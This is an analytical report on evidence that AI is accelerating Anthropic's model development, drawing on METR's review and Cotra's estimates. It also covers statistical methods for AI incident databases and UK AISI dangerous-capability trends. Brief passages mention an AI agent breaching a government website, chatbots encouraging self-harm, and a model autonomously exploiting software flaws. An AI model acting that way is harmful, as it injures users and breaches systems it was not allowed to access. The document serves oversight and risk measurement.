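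A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations, but this minimum applies to the earlier period used for comparison, so the faster pace does not have to last as long. The first condition requires detection and the second requires attribution, but "plausible" is a much weaker standard than the one climate scientists use to attribute warming to a cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and their algorithmic efficiency each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

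Anthropic revised the threshold in July to address the case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. It acknowledges that this has been hard to turn into a measurable test.

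### One model, two very different ratios

Anthropic measures acceleration with a slope ratio. It fits a trend with a breakpoint to the AECI scores of its best models, then divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, applied this method with breaks at different models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next model, the ratio was about 4.3.

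The higher ratio is unstable because its final slope depends on the difference between two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, that came out only two months apart. Over that interval, an error of 1 point in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. With the break at Opus 4.5, the final segment lasts about four and a half months, and the same error changes the ratio by less than 0.2. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the higher ratio would have been about 2.1 instead of 4.3.

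Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which scored close to the old trend. The company had fitted a straight line to eight models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate.

Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, even though it looked like evidence for the old pace, because the ratio uses a frontier series and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. It was also weak evidence against an acceleration. Mythos belongs to a different and probably larger family of models, so Opus 4.7 may show only that the Mythos gains had not yet reached the Opus family.

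At the time, Anthropic attributed the upward bend to human research rather than AI, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card.

### METR's assessment

By autumn 2026 there were more models to measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers examined Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

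Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their AECI analysis gave these ratios:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
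| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from trying different analysis choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects the spacing of capability scores. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Progress therefore probably accelerated, but the benchmark data alone are not enough to tell whether the pace rose slightly or more than doubled.

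The ratio is lower with all developers included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The later internal models improved too quickly to fit that pattern.

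These models are not all independent evidence, though. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them have the same dates as public models and are probably different versions of the same underlying networks. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their calculation assumes that progress has doubled in speed and that the causes multiply each other's effects (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the effects add up instead, the figure is 1.8.

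Some of METR's reasons are public. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more experiments. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

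The timing of the speed-up makes it harder to attribute mainly to AI, because Anthropic developed its late-2025 models with help from earlier, weaker ones. METR therefore thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025, and that AI is the main cause only of the current pace. But its main analysis fits a single straight line from October 2025, which implies a constant pace. If other factors supplied half of the extra pace at first and a fifth a year later, their contribution must have shrunk about as fast as AI's grew.

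That could happen if a new training method produced large gains at first and smaller ones later, while AI assistance made up the difference. The trend may also be less straight than it looks. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can see the AECI trend, but they cannot check whether Anthropic's algorithms improved faster or how METR arrived at 80%. They also cannot assess every rival explanation. dprkay points to an Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation appears in METR's report only as a redacted non-AI factor.

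METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

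### The rival explanations

If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up some months after researchers start using capable models. It should keep speeding up as the models improve, unless something else slows it, and other companies with similar tools should speed up too. Other causes would produce different patterns, so comparing the patterns can help identify the cause, as fingerprinting does in climate research.

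If more compute caused the speed-up, Anthropic's training compute would have started growing faster beforehand, and models that did not use the extra compute would have gained less. METR saw the internal figures and rejected faster compute growth as the explanation. But a steady growth rate can still include an unusually large training run, and dprkay wonders whether METR's statement rules out only a steeper trend, not a one-time jump from a larger model. Compute for experiments could also matter.

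*New training methods.* A major new training method should change a company's pace of progress when the company adopts it, whether or not AI helped with the research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this explanation after METR's report appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have gained later from the same method.

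This explanation fits both the public ECI and the AECI, and accounts for why the industry's frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. It predicts that Anthropic's progress will now stay on a straight line. But it does not rule out METR's view of the current pace, because AI assistance could be sustaining a speed-up that a training method started.

Hiring more researchers should speed up progress as they join and learn the work. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5 to 2 times a year. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so steady growth in staff would be part of the earlier trend. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if it sped up or the new staff were unusually productive.

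*Targeted benchmarks.* If Anthropic had focused its training on the benchmarks in the AECI, scores should have risen faster on those tasks than on new, private or open-ended ones. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, considers the link to broader capability uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The public ECI shows a similar break, but it shares many benchmarks with the AECI, so it is only a partial check. Running old and new Claude models on fresh private tasks would be a better check.

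If Anthropic had only started releasing finished models sooner, progress would look faster by release date but not by the date the models were ready. For example, if the delay fell from four months to one month over a year, that year's releases would show 15 months of progress in 12 months, making progress look 1.25 times as fast. METR avoided most of this problem by including unreleased models and dating them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. A shorter delay is therefore unlikely to explain much of the doubling.

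One exceptional model could explain part of the speedup. A single breakthrough should raise scores once, after which progress should return to its old rate. The current pace is 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15, so the past year brought about 14 extra points. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which would account for about 40% of the extra points if the scale has stayed the same since April. Without that jump, the pace would still have been about 1.5 times the old one.

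dprkay obtained a similar result by refitting METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after the jump. One exceptional model can therefore explain part of the apparent doubling, but not the continued faster rise.

The strongest alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for the faster progress is a new training method, which explains both the size and the date of the change without requiring a very large speed-up in researchers' work. METR's argument against this explanation probably depends on the redacted evidence.

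### From doubled progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument assumes that a model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace raises yearly growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. With compute still tripling, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold. Since 27 is 3³, that is three times the normal rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of the progress instead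 of half, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

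If experiment compute is unchanged, doubling the rate of progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of accelerated progress, AI may have to make researchers about 10 times as fast, but considers much higher or lower values plausible. Each researcher would do everything 10 times as fast, including thinking and reading. Ten times as many researchers working at normal speed would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

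The result is sensitive to the assumptions. These calculations leave out the allowance for harder ideas and assume that algorithms normally supply half of the progress:

| Assumption | Algorithmic progress | Required labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 times |
| AI makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times |
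| AI doubles overall progress, labour exponent 0.7 | 3 times as fast | 4.8 times |
| AI doubles overall progress, labour exponent 0.3 | 3 times as fast | 39 times |

Cotra's argument starts from the premise that AI caused the speed-up, so it isn't independent evidence that AI did. But it can be used to test that premise. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers only twice as fast, then under Cotra's assumptions AI could not have doubled overall progress, and other causes would have to explain much of the change.

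Measurements of researcher speed are poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a separate survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR thinks even these answers may be too high. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small.

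Data on code avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as fast, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The result is also only a lower limit, so it is compatible with Cotra's estimate but doesn't support a figure as high as 10.

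In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making technical staff four times as fast at everything. That judgement predates Anthropic's newer models, but even a fourfold speed-up is only at the bottom of the range Cotra thinks is needed to double progress.

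### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With errors as large as those in the AECI analysis, 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable.

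METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, telling investors in the document for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

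The attribution condition is the easiest of the three to meet, because it requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial role. It is less clear whether the pace has doubled. The policy requires comparing the pace with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, but METR's baseline is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR recognises that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in that period, which would make its estimate of the speedup too high.

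It is even harder to judge whether the trend will lead to further acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine the redacted analysis. If AI's contribution is compounding, Anthropic's next few models should score above the current trend line, which rises about 29 AECI points a year. If they stay on the line, nostalgebraist's explanation would become more likely, although AI could still be preventing a slowdown.

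## When more reported incidents mean more incidents

Reports of AI systems causing harm have risen along with the systems' capabilities. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The number may have risen because AI systems have become more dangerous, but people also use them more, and journalists may pay more attention when they fail.

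### Three factors in every count

The number of reports depends on three things:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. The incident rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use. The chance of being recorded is the chance that somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and reports it, and that an editor or a program accepts the report into the database.

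Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and a database records 10% of the harmful cases, or about 10 incidents. If the database records 20 incidents the next year, people may have used the chatbot twice as much, each use may have become twice as likely to cause harm, or the database may have recorded 20% of the cases. Use may also have quadrupled while the rate of harm halved. More reports would not show which of these happened, because the count depends only on the product of use, the rate of harm, and the share of cases recorded.

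To find out whether systems have become safer, an analyst has to isolate the incident rate.

A database that always misses 90% of incidents still shows the right growth rate, just as a constant proportional error in task lengths doesn't change the doubling time of time horizons. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats trends as more reliable than totals. This reasoning holds only while the share of missed incidents stays about the same.

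### Counting the hurricanes nobody saw

Climate scientists had the same problem with Atlantic storms. The number of recorded tropical storms has risen since the late nineteenth century, but before satellites began monitoring the whole ocean in the 1960s, a storm far from land could go unrecorded if no ship or aircraft encountered it.

In *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Vecchi and Knutson (2008) estimated how many storms were missing from earlier records. They compared the paths of satellite-era storms with the recorded positions of ships in earlier years. They counted a storm as detected if it reached land or if ships came close enough to meet its strong winds. They then estimated the gap in each year's record from the share of satellite-era storms that would have gone undetected that year.

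Adding the missing storms removed most of the long-term trend. The adjusted count still rose slightly between 1878 and 2006, but the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues found in *Impact of Duration Thresholds on Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Counts* (2010) that almost all of the rise in the original record came from storms that lasted two days or less, which ships were especially likely to miss. Hurricanes that struck the United States were much harder to miss, and their number shows no significant long-term rise.

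The correction shows that better observation could account for most of the apparent increase in storms. It assumes that early storms followed similar paths to modern ones and lasted about as long, and its uncertainty is too wide to prove that the number of storms stayed constant.

To apply this test to AI, researchers would sample incidents from 2025 and check which ones they would have found using the news outlets, search terms and editorial rules of 2020. Deaths might be comparable to hurricanes that reach land, because they are harder to overlook than a wrong answer from a chatbot. But someone still has to connect a death to AI, and people have probably become more likely to do so.

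### How incident databases find and date events

The AI Incident Database, the source of the AI Index figures, has collected cases since 2020 in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. People submit news reports and other public sources, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the editors combine reports about the same event into one incident. According to Stanford HAI, this process gives better records than automatic collection, but it is slower and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

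The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

- A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
- A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.
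- The models then label the individual articles, and the most common label among them decides the label of the event.
- The monitor compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

The monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the human editors of the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* groups articles into events automatically, which can split one story into several incidents. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Two entries in the live monitor show how this can happen. One, dated 10 November 2026, covers Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The monitor labelled it an incident, although the breach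 was five months old. The other, dated 9 November 2026, describes students who cheated in exams with AI glasses in 2023.

Follow-up stories can create an apparent trend by themselves. If 100 incidents a year produce 10 follow-ups that the monitor counts as separate incidents, the total is 110. If greater public interest raises the number of follow-ups to 40, the total becomes 140, a 27% rise with no additional incidents.

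Definitions and classification methods also affect the count. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 18,900 events, but this figure includes hazards, such as a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. More such predictions would raise the total even if nobody was harmed. The OECD also replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024, and has been relabelling earlier events with the new method. Until it finishes, comparisons between counts from before and after the change mix two methods.

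Even a correct list of incidents may not measure the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described two individual cases, while the 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, and the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Most of that difference probably reflects new information about how common such conversations are, since the 2024 entries included no comparable figures.

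### Media attention and shares of coverage

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Journalists can also shift their attention between topics. An AI Incident Database analysis of press reports suggests they did so after 2018, when coverage of incidents with robots fell sharply while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing.

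One way to adjust for growing interest in AI is to measure incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD monitor shows a decline on this measure, but a smaller share does not mean fewer incidents or safer systems. If incidents double while AI news triples because of product launches and stock prices, the share falls by a third.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares. It sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that their shares of coverage follow increasing, intermittent or declining patterns. The OECD presents these as changes in attention, with some risks becoming more visible relative to others. A theme's share can decline while its number of reports increases. For example, if a theme goes from 30 of 100 reports in one year to 45 of 300 in the next, its share halves although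 its count grows by 50%.

Comparing categories helps to test explanations. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Growing interest in AI failures of every kind cannot be the only cause, because it should have raised reports in every category. Fraud may have become more common, or journalists may have become more interested in fraud than in discrimination.

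Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents occurred, including those missing from both. Suppose one contains 300 incidents, another contains 1,000, and 200 appear in both. The larger database contains two thirds of the incidents in the smaller one. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 1,500. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For AI incidents the estimate would probably be too low, because both databases rely on the news, and a widely reported incident is likely to enter both. Repeating the calculation each year could still show whether coverage was improving.

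### Testing the rise from 233 to 362

The two yearly totals may not be final, since Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps adding incidents from earlier years. The 2025 edition of the AI Index already gave the 2024 total as 233, so that figure may leave out later additions. If so, both totals date from a few months after the end of their year, and the comparison is reasonably fair as long as the editors worked at the same speed. Comparing an updated 2024 total with a fresh 2025 total would understate the rise. For instance, if editors had since added 20% to the 2024 figure, the apparent increase would shrink from 55% to 29%.

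The simplest test of whether chance could explain the rise uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a count of 362 has a standard deviation of about √362, or 19. The ratio of the two years is 362/233 = 1.55, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is

√(1/362 + 1/233) = 0.084

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 1.32 to 1.83. The interval excludes 1, so chance variation in independent incidents does not explain the rise.

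AI incidents aren't fully independent, though. A new image generator can lead to many similar cases, and one widely reported fraud can prompt journalists to look for others. Counts therefore vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which is called overdispersion. Suppose that for every 20 isolated incidents there is one wave of 10 related ones. The ratio of the variance to the mean is then (20 × 1² + 10²)/(20 + 10) = 4, instead of 1 for a Poisson distribution. This doubles the standard error, so the count is only as precise as one based on a quarter as many independent incidents.

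The underlying rate can also vary from year to year, for example because of elections or other news that competes for journalists' time. A negative binomial model allows for this:

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected count, and α is the square of the typical relative variation in the rate. If the rate usually varies by 20%, α is 0.04. The second term grows faster than the first, so this kind of variation matters most for large counts. The assumption about variation has a large effect on the interval:

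| Assumption | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Incidents are independent | 1.32 to 1.83 |
| Variance is four times the mean | 1.12 to 2.16 |
| Underlying rate varies by 20% from year to year | 0.87 to 2.77 |

The last interval includes 1, and ordinary variation of about 15% would be enough for that. Two yearly totals give no information about the size of this variation. Monthly counts give some, but they can understate it if busy months tend to follow one another (autocorrelation).

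Even the narrowest interval describes only the number of recorded incidents. If the chance of an incident being recorded had risen from 10% to 15.5%, reports would have increased by 55% without any increase in harmful events. A database that already recorded 90% of incidents could not improve that much, but one that records a small fraction easily could. The Poisson test does not account for changes in reporting. Ten times as many recorded incidents in each year would make the interval much narrower, but the increase could still be due to better reporting.

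A survey of companies by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey provides a check that doesn't depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents, both in 2024 and in 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey therefore suggests that incidents became more frequent at the affected companies, but gives no sign that they spread to more companies. The rise in frequency is based on few respondents. If 40 companies had reported incidents in each year, the rise would be from 12 companies to 20, just short of significance at the 5% level. Companies may also have become better at noticing incidents.

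### Adding exposure and reporting delays

Analysts can include exposure in a regression of incident counts on time:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × time

The term log(exposure) is an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so the model predicts twice as many incidents when use doubles, and b measures the change in incidents per unit of use. A negative binomial version also allows for overdispersion. Neither version separates the incident rate from the chance that an incident is recorded, so b reflects changes in both.

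Recent months need a further correction, because many of their incidents have not yet been reported. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. They work out from older data what share of cases usually arrives within a given time, then divide the recent count by that share:

corrected count = recorded count / share usually recorded by now

If a database has 4 incidents for the past month and usually has 20% of a month's final total by this stage, the corrected count is 20. A count of 4 has a 95% Poisson interval of about 1 to 10, so the corrected figure could be from 5 to 51, which makes a single corrected month poor evidence of a surge.

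*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), it found that 97.7% of incidents since 2021 had entered the record within four months, with a median delay of one day. It corrected the counts for the last four months by at most a factor of five. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, but delays of several years were common before 2019. An analyst who applied those older delays to recent months would predict many late reports that will never arrive.

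### Self-driving cars, counted by two dates

The same study found that the trend in incidents with self-driving cars depends on how the incidents are dated. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, which produced 565 media reports. When they dated incidents by when they happened, the expected number rose by 44% every 37 months (95% interval 11% to 87%), or about 12% a year. When they used report dates, the trend was downward.

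Both trends can be correct. Suppose that four crashes in an early period each led to 20 articles, and eight crashes in a later period each led to five. Crashes would have doubled while articles fell from 80 to 40. The study's series by report date was also much more uneven, with a variance at least 12 times its mean, compared with 1.2 times for incidents counted by the month they happened. A few crashes that each attracted many articles would produce this difference. Incident dates are therefore better for studying when harm occurred, while report dates better reflect media attention.

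The evidence for the rise by incident date is less clear than the interval suggests. A straight line fitted to monthly counts gave an increase of 0.006 incidents a month with a p-value of 0.775, so a steady rate would often produce a slope this large. The researchers say the two results are not directly comparable because one uses a standardised time scale, but changing the time scale does not affect significance. The two slopes are also similar in size, since 0.006 a month adds up to 0.22 over 37 months, or 36% of the average count of 0.62. Given the reported variance, the straight line should have been significant too. The p-value may be a mistake or come from a different part of the data.

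Abraham and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects greater visibility as the industry expanded and reporting improved. To adjust for how much the vehicles were driven, they divided incidents by the autonomous miles companies reported in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell over the period, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The incidents came from many places but the miles came only from California, so faster growth in driving elsewhere would distort the trend.

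California also requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which allows a direct check on the news-based count. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to no more than 0.20, which was not significant.

Counts from the two sources even moved in opposite directions when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's mandatory collision reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average monthly count for the whole industry rose slightly over the next six months, as media coverage increased. That rise was not significant, but anyone relying on the news-based count would have missed the large fall in Cruise's collisions.

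### When use grows faster than incidents

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the mileage record, so researchers use substitutes. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted measure shifted to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the unadjusted count surged. Incidents averaged 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, the most in any period they identified. Yet the adjusted measure was close to its long-term average, because the tools had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether risk had returned to normal or the star count had grown faster than exposure.

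Adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase. People search for deepfakes more when journalists are interested in them, but also when harmful deepfakes become more common.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, made a similar comparison for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They built an incident index from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, processed text and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they left out any one data source, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

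The result depends more on news reports and lawsuits than those figures suggest. When the researchers excluded both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the ratio rose sharply instead. They attribute this partly to missing 2023 data in the company disclosures that remained. Those disclosures also count actions such as closing accounts, which can increase because a company enforces its rules more strictly.

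Changes in reporting could also lower the ratio of recorded incidents to use. Journalists can cover only so many cases, and a type of failure that was news in 2023 may be too familiar to report in 2025. If use and harmful events both grew 19-fold, but the press covered a fifth as large a share of those events, the recorded ratio would still fall by 80%. The comparison is good evidence that recorded incidents have grown more slowly than use, but weaker evidence that each use has become safer. Even if each use is safer, the number of incidents could still be rising because use is growing so quickly.

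### Crashes per mile

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has much better data. It knows how far its cars have driven, and US rules require it to report crashes. Analysts can divide crashes by miles and compare the resulting rate with the rate for human drivers.

When exposure, such as miles driven, is known, a rising number of crashes need not be alarming. If a company drives three times as many miles and its crash rate falls by a third, it has twice as many crashes. Reporting also matters less, but it still affects the comparison with human drivers, because the police never hear about some injury crashes and analysts have to estimate how many. Suppose a company's cars appear to have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the estimate of the human rate is 50% too high. The cars would actually have 70% fewer, which is still a large difference.

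To tell whether a company's crash rate is rising or falling, an analyst would need rates for successive periods on similar roads, not a single comparison with human drivers. A move from city streets to freeways could change the crash rate without any change in the software. Mileage that is enough to measure injury crashes may also be too little to measure deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving would lead to only about three deaths in 250 million miles. With so few deaths, a moderate difference in the death rate would be hard to detect.

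### Software flaws found and exploited

Counts of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into a system, are hard to interpret when detection improves quickly. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Many flaws exist for years before anyone finds them, so better detection can raise the count even if software hasn't become less secure.

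Analysts can also look at the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit, but this share can stay steady while the number of exploited flaws rises. Suppose recorded flaws double from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws then doubles from 700 to 1,400. A Poisson comparison gives a ratio of 2.0 with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.2, so chance would be an unlikely explanation unless exploited flaws were heavily clustered.

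If better detection had mainly uncovered obscure flaws that attackers could not use, the exploited share would have fallen. A steady share would suggest that many of the additional flaws were useful to attackers, or that attackers had become faster at exploiting flaws in general. Better detection of attacks could also have kept the share up. The second year's share might still rise, because attackers would have had only weeks to exploit the flaws published at the end of that year. To compare the years fairly, an analyst would count the flaws exploited within a fixed time of publication, such as 90 days, and leave out any published less than 90 days before the data were collected.

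## Dangerous capabilities and how much evidence is enough

Incident counts record harm only after it has happened. To warn of danger earlier, evaluators test whether new models could carry out a cyberattack, help someone misuse biology, or copy themselves to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is one of the main public sources of these test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models. Most of the report's charts show the best result so far, so the plotted values cannot fall, as in other frontier series.

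### Cyberattack skill

AISI estimates cyber time horizons from self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. In the Trends Report, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, based on models released between late 2024 and February 2026.

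The difference between eight months and 4.7 months reflects several changes. The eight-month figure is an average over a period that began well before reasoning models, whereas the 4.7-month figure starts with them. AISI also used expert estimates of task lengths in the Trends Report, but by the later analysis it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. The switch from a 50% to an 80% success rate probably matters less, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both rates.

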